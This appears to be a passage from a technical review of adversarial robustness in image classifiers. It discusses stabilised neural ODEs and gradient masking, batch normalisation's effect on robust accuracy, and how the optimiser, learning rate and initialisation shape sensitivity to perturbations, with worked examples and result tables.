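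More and colleagues also connect this gap to a version of the law for any bounded distribution, which requires L to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). They find that the order of this bound stays the same across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but depends on the attacker's limit among functions with small error. The original bound is very weak for images because d is so large. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling n raises it by about 0.02%. The stronger law relies on isoperimetry, which real images may or may not satisfy.

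### Networks built as stable differential equations

A residual block computes x + F(x), which resembles one step in numerically solving the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) replace a stack of such blocks with the equation itself and let a solver choose the number and size of the steps. Researchers hope that a stable equation will bring the states of a clean and a perturbed image closer together before the network classifies them.

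A neural ODE can amplify the difference between two states even when it meets the obvious stability condition, which is that the eigenvalues of F's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) all have negative real parts. This can happen when the Jacobian is non-normal, as with the optimiser's update operator. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, but a difference of (0, 1) grows to a length of 3.7 by time 1 before it eventually decays. Because a neural ODE stops at a fixed time, it may stop before the difference has decayed.

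Meunier and colleagues give a condition that works, based on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose. If the eigenvalues of this symmetric part never exceed λ, the distance between two states grows by at most a factor of e^(λt) over time t. When λ is zero or below, no two states move apart. In the example, the largest such eigenvalue is 4, so the condition correctly allows for growth.

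The numerical solution can lose this property. For a skew-symmetric Jacobian, the exact equation only rotates the states, but the simplest solver, which adds a small multiple of F at each step, also lengthens them. If the rotation per step is 0.1, the difference between any two states grows by 0.5% per step and is 64% larger after 100 steps. The Cayley transform avoids this growth, so the same theory also leads to the orthogonal layers described earlier.

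Pulling all states together isn't enough for robustness either, because it can shrink the distances between classes as much as it shrinks the perturbation. The equation has to pull states of the same class together while keeping the classes apart.

*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) introduces Zubov-Net. A ResNet-18 turns the image into a starting state, and a neural ODE moves that state. Each class has its own target point and a learned function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The network chooses the class with the lowest V at the final state. During training, one loss term makes V agree with where the ODE carries the states, and another pushes the regions of different classes apart.

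Luo, Zou and Huang also derive a certified radius, but it does not certify the networks they trained. The formula divides by the Lipschitz constant of the ResNet-18, which their training does not limit. It also requires the agreement term to be exactly zero, which is impossible with more than one class. Their own theorem implies that a zero agreement term would make the classes' regions disjoint. But they define a class's region as the states where 1 − e^(−V) is below 1, which includes every state because V is finite, so all the regions coincide.

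### Zubov-Net and gradient masking

The main objection to such defences is the title of a 2022 paper by Huang, Yu and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might Be from Obfuscated Gradients*. "Obfuscated" here means masked. Meunier and colleagues had noted that two earlier defences of this type relied on the numerical scheme to make gradient attacks harder to compute, and came with no guarantee.

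Zubov-Net's own results fit this objection. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) of Zubov-Net and two earlier stabilised neural ODEs at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, twice the usual limit. VNI is a transfer attack, which generates its adversarial examples using other networks.

| | Ten-step PGD | VNI | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 56.8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 3.3 |
| LyaNet | 55.2 | 22.9 | 16.2 | 4.3 |
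| Zubov-Net | 59.4 | 23.1 | 24.9 | 6.8 |

PGD should do the most damage of the first three attacks because it has full access to the network, but VNI and Square Attack both do far more. All three networks therefore fail the transfer test described earlier, and the PGD figures greatly overstate their robustness.

Stabilisation is probably not the only cause, because the PGD attack was evidently ineffective even on a network without a differential equation. In the same experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 52.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 52.0% at 16/255, although a single-step attack at 8/255 left it with only 39.7%. By comparison, Crawford and colleagues' ordinary ResNet50 kept only 0.7% at 8/255. The PGD results from these experiments therefore cannot be used to rank any of these designs.

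Luo, Zou and Huang cite the 2022 paper as an example of a stable architecture but do not discuss its warning. Their AutoAttack results show that a little robustness remains under a stronger test. Zubov-Net kept 6.8%, more than the other two stabilised networks, but three adversarially trained networks kept between 12.3% and 25.1%. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, gave 25.8%, only 0.7 points above the best of those three.

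One of their experiments tests stability in a way that gradient masking cannot affect. They changed the training loss to let the equation pull states towards their targets more strongly, and the measured pull doubled. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.8% on clean pictures, and by 0.1 to 4.6 points on all five kinds of random noise and blur in the test.

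## Batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network. Many image networks, including ResNets, use it because it usually speeds up training and makes training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Adding it to networks trained only on clean data has mostly lowered their robust accuracy, so a change that stabilises training does not always make a network more robust.

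### The layer in training and in use

Batch normalisation acts on each unit separately. During training, it takes the unit's values h on all the pictures in a batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value with

γ × (h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β.

The optimiser learns γ and β, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a batch of four pictures. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the fourth value were 15 instead of 7, the first picture's output would be −0.93, even though that picture had not changed.

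A trained network may have to classify one picture at a time, so the layer normally replaces μ and σ² with averages stored during training. It then multiplies h by a constant slope, γ/√(σ² + c), and adds another constant. With γ = 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is about 10, so a weight matrix with a spectral norm of 1 followed by this layer can stretch a change in the input about tenfold.

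The layer also makes some measures of the weights hard to interpret. Doubling the weights that feed into it doubles h, μ and σ, so the output stays the same apart from the small effect of c. But the spectral norm of those weights doubles, and the curvature of the loss with respect to them falls to a quarter of its value.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, argued that it reduces "internal covariate shift", in which the distribution of earlier layers' outputs changes as those layers learn, so later layers have to keep readjusting. Santurkar and colleagues later argued that it works by smoothing the loss surface. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) lists a third explanation, that it separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, and notes that the mechanism is still not fully clear.

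The stabilising effect has limits. Yang and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradients grow exponentially with depth in networks with many normalised layers. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST and found that the normalised ones stopped being trainable at around 40 layers, roughly the depth this theory predicts, while unnormalised ones were mostly still trainable at 60. In convolutional VGG networks, however, batch normalisation made it possible to train deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, they could train at most 13 layers without it, but networks of 16 and 19 layers trained well with it.

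### Robust accuracy with and without the layer

Galloway and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained only on clean data. They trained the pairs themselves, except on ImageNet, where they took pretrained networks from a public library. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD. They set the ℓ∞ limit on standardised images, which in the usual units is about 2/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.6/255 for ImageNet. These limits are small enough to avoid the floor effect. For MNIST they used a similar attack with 100 steps. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy without batch normalisation, then with it.

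| Network and data | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 / 93.0 | 77.8 / 67 | 40.3 / 28.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 69 / 58 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 90.4 / 91.5 | 60.7 / 65.4 | 32.8 / 22.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 / 97.9 | 93.0 / 76.6 | 66.7 / 22.9 |

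For the ImageNet figures, an answer is correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. The WideResNet "without" batch normalisation still has one normalisation layer, just before the classifier.

Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 44 points in every pair, while clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points. A different learning rate can't explain this, because the two VGG8 networks on CIFAR-10 used the same one. On ImageNet, batch normalisation raised VGG16's accuracy under random noise but lowered it under attack, so testing with noise can't replace testing with an attack.

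Gradient masking would matter here if it made the unnormalised networks look more robust than they are. Galloway and colleagues checked this with a transfer test on ImageNet. The unnormalised VGG11 had 58.8% top-1 accuracy on adversarial examples made on its normalised counterpart, but only 1.2% under a stronger direct attack, so the direct attack clearly had enough gradient information. They did not use AutoAttack, a stricter test, and they say the study is not a formal security evaluation.

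Weight decay narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between the unnormalised and normalised networks but did not close it. On MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, the unnormalised network reached 53.2% without weight decay and the normalised one reached 8.6%. With weight decay, they reached 87.9% and 66.2%.

### The reverse result under adversarial training

Batch normalisation can raise robustness when the training images are adversarial. In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) adversarially trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without the layer. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, adding it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.5% to 39.4% and clean accuracy from 65.1% to 75.5%. At 16/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.9% to 22.5%. On MNIST, at their largest training limit, the network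 collapsed without the layer, but with it reached 94.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.3.

The layer also greatly reduced the gradient norm and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during adversarial training, so lower sharpness went with higher robustness. But if Santurkar and colleagues are right that the layer also smooths the loss in ordinary training, lower sharpness went with lower robustness there. The simplest explanation is that the layer makes whichever loss the network trains on easier to minimise, and only the adversarial loss rewards robustness.

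Training on a mix of clean and adversarial images can cancel the benefit of batch normalisation. The two kinds of image produce different means and variances inside the network, and a single set of statistics fits neither well. Sridhar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on both with equal weight, using a perturbation limit of 16/255. Adding batch normalisation lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 51.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.5% to 12.5%.

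Xie and Yuille (2019) described this problem earlier in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They found that removing clean images from training raised robustness the most. Using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images also worked, as did group normalisation, which computes its statistics from one image at a time.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from adversarial training. On ImageNet, their ResNet50 reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 23.6% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for adversarial training with batch normalisation.

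### Stable layers in an unstable network

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, give a mathematical reason for the vulnerability. They prove that for any depth m there are networks with batch normalisation whose input Lipschitz constant is at least C × e^(am), for positive constants C and a that do not depend on m. These networks have linear activation functions and orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, so checking the matrices one by one would not reveal the exponential growth.

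Two units and a batch of two pictures are enough to show the mechanism. The activations form a table with one row per picture and one column per unit. The basic version of the proof leaves out the subtraction of the mean, so normalising only rescales each column to length 1. If the two units respond almost identically, their columns are nearly parallel. If the angle between the columns is 1°, the normalised batch is only 0.012 away from one whose columns are exactly parallel. That second batch is rank-deficient, so one column carries no information beyond the other.

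Now let each layer mix the units with a 30° rotation and normalise again. The rotation turns the two columns into a weighted sum and a weighted difference. The difference is short, and stretching it back to length 1 magnifies the small part in which the columns disagree. The angle roughly doubles at each layer until it becomes large:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
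| Angle between the columns | 1° | 2° | 4° | 8° | 16° | 29° | 48° | 66° |

In the rank-deficient batch, the columns stay parallel because any combination of them lies on the same line. After seven layers, the two batches are at least 0.77 apart, so the network has magnified the distance between them at least 62 times. Columns that start 0.001° apart need about ten more layers to separate as far, by which point the network has magnified the distance about 62,000 times.

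Soleymani and colleagues also show that this sensitivity can change a decision by adding a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. Both batches then have a margin that does not shrink with depth, but the change needed to turn one batch into the other shrinks exponentially. They extend the proof to layers that subtract the mean and to ReLU networks. They also prove that the output can be just as sensitive to the weights, by moving the difference between the two batches into the first layer's weights.

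### How far the proof carries

The instability already arises in a single layer. A 45° rotation turns two columns of equal length into their sum and difference, which are perpendicular, so one layer can take the columns from any angle, however small, to 90°. Without the constant c, a single normalised layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem shows growth with depth because its proof starts deeper networks from closer pairs. The norms of the weight matrices don't reflect the instability because it comes from dividing by a small number.

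With c included, a layer with γ = 1 can magnify a change by at most 1/√c, which is about 32 for the value of 0.001 that Galloway and colleagues used in their MNIST depth experiment. A very large magnification therefore requires several layers.

The weights are also a worst case, chosen to separate one particular pair of batches. When Soleymani and colleagues applied random perturbations to generic inputs, the magnification barely changed with depth. Trained networks don't become steadily less robust with depth either. In Galloway and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, normalised VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers kept 28.5%, 28.9% and 30.0% accuracy under attack.

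In the proof, changing the batch also changes the lengths by which the layer divides. A deployed network normally divides by fixed, stored numbers, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But fixing those numbers doesn't make the two-unit example safe. If the seven layers store the column lengths measured on the first batch, together they amount to one fixed matrix, which still stretches some change at least 62 times. That change moves the two units in opposite directions, which almost never happens in the data. As in Ma's linear model, the sensitivity lies in a direction along which the training data hardly vary. With the lengths fixed, every picture is equally exposed, whatever the rank of the batch, so the contrast between full-rank and rank-deficient inputs no longer explains the sensitivity.

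### Noise that adds new directions

Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea on images. A typical image, treated as a matrix of pixel values, has a few large singular values and many small ones, so it is close to a low-rank matrix. They predicted that noise that adds new singular directions would do more damage than equally large noise that changes only the existing singular values.

The experiments compared four kinds of random noise, equal in overall size before clipping to the valid pixel range. One was independent for every pixel, one changed only the image's singular values, one added a random offset to each row, and one added a random offset to each column. The networks were small convolutional ones trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a pretrained ResNet56 for CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. Noise in the singular values generally harmed accuracy, confidence and margins the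 least. In one example, it made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8 without changing the network's prediction, while pixel noise that was hard to see did change it.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they also trained matching networks without batch normalisation. The networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under weak noise and then lost accuracy sharply as it increased, while those without it tended to lose accuracy more gradually. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' noise results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

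The link to the theorem is weaker than the agreement suggests. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with one row per picture, but the experiments vary the rank of a single picture. A picture's rank does not determine the rank of its batch. For example, two copies of one full-rank picture make a batch of rank 1. Soleymani and colleagues also do not state whether the networks used stored or batch statistics in these tests. Pretrained networks normally use stored statistics, and if these networks did, the theorem would not cover the experiments.

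The rank explanation does not easily account for row and column offsets, which did much more harm than noise in the singular values even though they often left measures of a picture's effective rank unchanged or lowered them. Whether the noise alters the blank parts of a picture may matter more. Changing only the existing singular values leaves blank rows and columns blank, whereas the other three kinds of noise can fill the empty border of a digit with patterns that never occurred in training.

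All of this noise is random, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging change. Soleymani and colleagues did not run such an attack on the trained networks.

### Fragile features and mismatched statistics

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) offer a rival explanation in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that batch normalisation shifts networks towards fragile features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. Most of the pairs in the table above fit this account, since the layer raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The MNIST pair needs a further explanation, because its robust accuracy fell by 44 points with no gain in clean accuracy.

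In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took CIFAR-10 networks that had already learned fragile features and adversarially trained only their batch normalisation layers. The networks gained moderate robustness, whereas the same training on randomly initialised networks gave no meaningful robustness. Rescaling and shifting existing features can therefore make a network harder to fool, even if the features stay the same.

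Vlaar (2025) points out in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* that batch normalisation layers usually hold less than 0.2% of a network's trainable weights. In the workshop paper of the same name, Zeise and Vlaar study adversarial training that treats these layers differently from the rest of the network. A spectral measure that covers only the large weight matrices would miss any changes such training makes to the layers' parameters, γ and β.

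In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attribute the extra vulnerability of batch-normalised networks to the layer's stored statistics. Adversarial images shift the distribution of signals inside the network, so averages collected on clean images no longer match. They report that the extra vulnerability disappears when the layer uses the statistics of the test batch instead. This is hard to reconcile with Soleymani and colleagues' account, in which batch statistics cause the instability. The remedy may also depend on the whole batch being under attack, because subtracting the batch mean removes a shift that all the images share but would do little for one attacked image among many clean ones.

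Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, helps to separate these explanations. It computes the mean and variance over a layer's units for a single picture, in the same way during training and in use, so it has no stored statistics to mismatch and does not depend on other pictures. Benz and colleagues find that it also increases vulnerability, as do instance and group normalisation, which treat each picture separately too. Neither mismatched averages nor the rank of a batch can explain that result. Greater reliance on fragile features could, and so could division by a standard deviation that may be small, which all these layers perform.

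## The choice of optimiser, learning rate and initialisation

Networks with the same architecture can also differ in robustness because they were trained differently. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, but some are easier to attack than others. The optimiser, learning rate and starting weights determine which one a training run reaches.

### SGD and adaptive optimisers

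Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD with two adaptive optimisers, Adam and RMSProp. RMSProp rescales each weight's step much as Adam does, but without momentum.

They trained on seven image datasets, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and PreActResNet-18 without batch normalisation for the others. For each optimiser they tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. They then tested the networks with Gaussian noise and with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from the paper that introduced AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and then under an ℓ∞ attack, averaged over three runs.

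| Data (ℓ∞ limit) | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 98.7 / 31.5 | 99.1 / 8.8 | 98.9 / 7.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.03) | 91.2 / 22.3 | 91.0 / 5.3 | 91.2 / 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255) | 90.2 / 21.3 | 90.7 / 13.9 | 90.5 / 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (1/255) | 59.8 / 18.8 | 61.1 / 14.4 | 60.4 / 17.9 |
| SVHN (2/255) | 96.1 / 49.8 | 96.5 / 47.5 | 96.4 / 46.3 |
| Caltech101 (2/255) | 70.8 / 27.9 | 72.3 / 22.0 | 73.8 / 1.9 |
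| Imagenette (2/255) | 89.4 / 14.3 | 89.8 / 6.2 | 89.8 / 6.2 |

On every dataset, SGD gave the highest accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at all three perturbation limits tested. It had the lowest clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, so better clean accuracy can't explain the advantage. The paper describes SGD as the most robust against all three kinds of perturbation, but there are small exceptions at the weakest settings. On CIFAR-100, for example, RMSProp kept 28.9% accuracy under the weakest ℓ2 attack, compared with 28.5% for SGD.

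The gap remained when Ma and colleagues added batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, networks trained with SGD then kept 48.6% accuracy, while those trained with the two adaptive optimisers kept 37.7% each. The gap also appeared in a network that classifies spoken words. Their test on a vision transformer is less informative, because they retrained only its final layers and every version kept less than 2% accuracy under the weakest ℓ∞ attack.

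None of the main runs used weight decay, which many practical training recipes include. Weight decay shrinks weights that the loss does not need, and these weights are central to Ma and colleagues' proposed explanation.

### Frequencies that the loss ignores

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). Ma and colleagues removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies, and the networks still classified the original test images accurately. The clean loss therefore does little to control how a network responds to the removed patterns.

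They then added noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by a similar amount whichever optimiser was used. As the frequency increased, the networks trained with SGD soon became almost insensitive to the noise, while those trained with Adam and RMSProp often lost much more accuracy.

To explain the difference, Ma and colleagues analysed linear models trained with gradient descent and with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam without memory. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount η, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction.

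A two-pixel example shows the effect. Suppose every training picture has the form (3s, s) for some number s, and the target is 10s. The output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is correct whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 10. The feature (3x₁ + x₂)/√10 determines the target, while (x₁ − 3x₂)/√10 is zero in every training picture, so its weight does not affect the loss.

Gradient descent and sign descent both start with zero weights. The gradient is always proportional to (3, 1), so gradient descent moves in that direction and stops at (3, 1). Sign descent raises both weights equally and stops near (2.5, 2.5).

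| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights (w₁, w₂) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Weight on the relevant feature | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Weight on the irrelevant feature | 0 | −1.58 |
| Largest output change per unit of ℓ2 change | 3.16 | 3.54 |
| Largest output change per unit of ℓ∞ change | 4 | 5 |
| Largest output change per unit of ℓ1 change | 3 | 2.5 |

Both models fit every training picture, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can move the second model's output 25% further than the first's. With an ℓ1 limit, the attacker can move the first model's output further, so in this small example neither optimiser produces a model that is more robust against every kind of attack.

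This happens only if the irrelevant feature mixes the pixels unevenly. Neither method would change the weight of a single pixel that is always zero, as in the earlier model with leftover weights.

Large random starting weights make gradient descent's solution fragile too, because gradient descent leaves the irrelevant weight where it began. Ma and colleagues conclude that gradient descent always gives the more robust linear model, but their argument assumes starting weights close to zero. Starting from (0.5, −1.5), sign descent reaches (3, 1), while gradient descent reaches (3.5, −0.5), which is more sensitive.

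In their test with three inputs, the loss under attack was 14.6% higher after sign descent. The effect can be much larger with more inputs. If only one direction matters and both methods start at zero, sign descent can produce a weight vector almost √d times as long, where d is the number of inputs, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. But if that direction weights all pixels equally, the two solutions are identical. The size of the effect in real networks therefore depends on the data, and the linear model can't predict it.

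### Lipschitz bounds across optimisers

In a linear model, the length of the weight vector is the Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 changes to the input. Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to their deep networks by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The table gives this bound, then the percentage accuracy averaged over noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. For CIFAR-100 and Caltech101, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the top five.

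| | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 / 78.0 | 5.8 / 65.6 | 6.2 / 63.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.8 / 78.0 | 8.1 / 67.6 | 5.1 / 71.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 / 63.2 | 28.7 / 57.7 | 37.8 / 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 / 55.7 | 41.9 / 45.3 | 41.7 / 47.6 |
| SVHN | 22.7 / 69.1 | 30.5 / 65.6 | 28.3 / 65.4 |
| Caltech101 | 18.5 / 71.4 | 26.2 / 55.0 | 45.8 / 53.2 |
| Imagenette | 24.0 / 67.6 | 28.6 / 58.9 | 27.1 / 58.0 |

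The networks trained with SGD have the lowest bound and the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. This result supports layer norms as a predictor of robustness more strongly than Liang and Huang's experiments do, where adversarially trained networks often had larger norms than ordinary ones.

The bound separates Adam from RMSProp less well. It orders them correctly on five datasets and wrongly on SVHN and Imagenette, which is not much better than guessing. The size of the difference in the bound also doesn't track the size of the difference in accuracy. Adam's bound is only 4% above SGD's on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy is 10 points lower, but 34% above on SVHN, where its accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The comparison also leaves out margins, so some of the difference in the bounds may come from the scale of the scores.

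### An earlier construction

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2019) shows a much larger gap in a theoretical example, a classification problem that Wilson and colleagues designed to show adaptive methods generalising badly. The first feature is the label, +1 or −1, and two more features always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that no other example shares, and each negative example has five.

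Adaptive methods give every feature that occurs in training a weight of the same size. SGD finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and this vector relies mainly on the first feature. With 50 positive and 50 negative training examples, an ℓ∞ change of about 0.01 is enough to flip a correct answer from the adaptive solution, compared with about 0.25 for SGD. As the number of examples grows, the change needed falls towards zero for the adaptive solution but stays near 0.25 for SGD.

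For ℓ2 changes, the figures are about 0.17 and 1. Khoury's formula gives 0.18 for the first because it does not use the shortest distance to the decision boundary, but the conclusion is the same.

The solutions in this example differ in clean accuracy, because the adaptive one labels every new example positive. The example shows that an optimiser can spread weight over useless features, but Ma and colleagues' experiments come closer to comparing two networks that perform equally well on clean data.

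Khoury also analysed adversarial training in linear regression with an ℓ2 limit. For nearly every limit there is a single best solution, which any reasonable optimiser finds. An attacker can exploit any non-zero weight, so the adversarial loss depends on weights that the clean loss ignores. Adversarial training therefore makes the choice of optimiser matter much less in linear regression, but Khoury's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that this doesn't carry over to deep networks. Non-adaptive methods consistently gave more robust networks in those experiments, where half of the 40 final networks were trained adversarially.

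### Muon in adversarial training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, added Muon to the comparison. They adversarially trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD with an adaptive step size. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images and then under ℓ∞ attack, for networks trained at the usual limit of 8/255. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that was most robust on a small validation set.

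| | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

Muon did best on the two wide convolutional networks and SGD on the other three. In a smaller ImageNet test with training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning of learning rate, warm-up and weight decay at that scale.

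Clean accuracy differs so much between the optimisers in this table that it is hard to separate their effect on robustness from how well the networks trained. On the transformers, AdamW failed to train, with accuracy barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On WideResNet-34-10, AdamW kept 61% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 55% for SGD and 56% for Muon. AdamW's lower robust accuracy on that network came with lower clean accuracy, which was not the case in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

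The paper's theoretical result is the ceiling described earlier, which Muon and weight decay together place on each weight matrix's spectral norm. With the weight decay of 0.0005 used in these experiments, the ceiling is about 2,000 per matrix unless the starting norm is higher. In a network with only three layers, multiplying these ceilings allows the scores to change by up to about 8 billion times as much as the input. Yan and colleagues say the ceiling is not a tight robustness certificate.

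The irrelevant-feature example suggests another reason Muon might behave differently from Adam. Muon makes the singular values of an update equal, whereas sign descent makes the sizes of its entries equal. In the two-pixel model, Muon's update points along (3, 1), so it reaches the same solution as gradient descent. More generally, when a weight matrix multiplies the input directly, Muon's update cannot add weight along a direction absent from all the training images. It can, however, enlarge updates along directions that are present but weak, such as high frequencies in real images. Testing this would require training with Muon on clean images and measuring sensitivity to noise in each frequency band, but Yan and colleagues trained only on adversarial images.

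### Learning rate and the kind of attack

The theory of stable minima favours large learning rates and small batches because both tighten the bound on sensitivity to the input. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) tested training settings with two kinds of attack that don't require seeing inside the network. Transfer attacks use adversarial examples made for other networks, while query attacks repeatedly submit pictures to the target network and use its answers to improve the perturbation.

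On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. The study also varied batch size, momentum and weight decay, and searched for combinations of settings that help against both kinds of attack.

Their explanation is that higher learning rates lead to flatter minima, where the loss also curves less as the input changes. For query attacks they use an existing lower limit on the perturbation an attacker needs,

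c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³,

where c is the required rise in loss, g the input gradient and σ the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, the limit is 0.5 when σ = 0 and 0.25 when σ = 1.

For transfer attacks, they argue that a less smooth target has gradients that agree less with those of the attacker's networks. Their formal upper bound on the chance that an attack transfers rises with the target's curvature, so the bound alone doesn't show that attacks transfer less to such a target. The argument holds only if the gradients' agreement falls by enough to outweigh the curvature, which has to be tested experimentally.

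The query results better indicate how robust a network is against an attacker with full access. A network that resists adversarial examples made for another network may still be easy to attack directly. Testing sharpness as a predictor of robustness with only transfer attacks could therefore make sharper networks look more robust.

Zimmer and Karame also cite a 2025 study they wrote with Andreina as evidence that the choice of optimiser has little effect on robustness. This conflicts with Ma and colleagues' results on all seven datasets, but the two studies may have used different attacks, training recipes and perturbation limits.

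### Initialisation, width and depth

In the two-pixel model, gradient descent preserves whatever irrelevant weight the network starts with, so smaller starting weights mean lower sensitivity. In 2022 Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness in deep learning*, examined how starting weights affect deep ReLU networks, together with width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers). They measure "perturbation stability", defined as

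P = average of ‖J(x)(x − x̂)‖,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input, and x̂ is a random point within ℓ2 distance ε of x. The average covers inputs, random points and random weights. Despite its name, a larger P means a less robust network.

To first order, a random change to the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit moves the output of a single-output network about 35 times less than the worst attack of the same size. With several outputs, P can also miss concentrated weaknesses. P is nearly the same whether J has ten singular values of 1 or a single one of 3.16, but an attacker can move the outputs about three times as far in the second case.

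Zhu and colleagues first study lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. This is typical of very wide networks with standard initialisation. For one common scheme, their upper limit on P/ε is proportional to

√(L³m/o) × e^(−m/L³) + 1,

where L is the depth, m the width and o the number of outputs. As width increases, the first term rises, peaks at m = L³/2 and then vanishes. For ten layers and ten outputs, the expression is about 137 at a width of 500 and 1.0 at a width of 16,384. More width therefore hurts in narrow networks, helps beyond the peak and eventually makes no difference. Networks trained on MNIST showed the same rise and fall.

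The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. ReLU removes about half of the signal's squared size at each layer. He initialisation compensates by doubling the variance of the weights, and the limit then grows with depth unless the network is very wide. LeCun initialisation does not compensate, so the limit is multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2), which is 1/16 for ten layers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation, and P fell with depth in their experiments.

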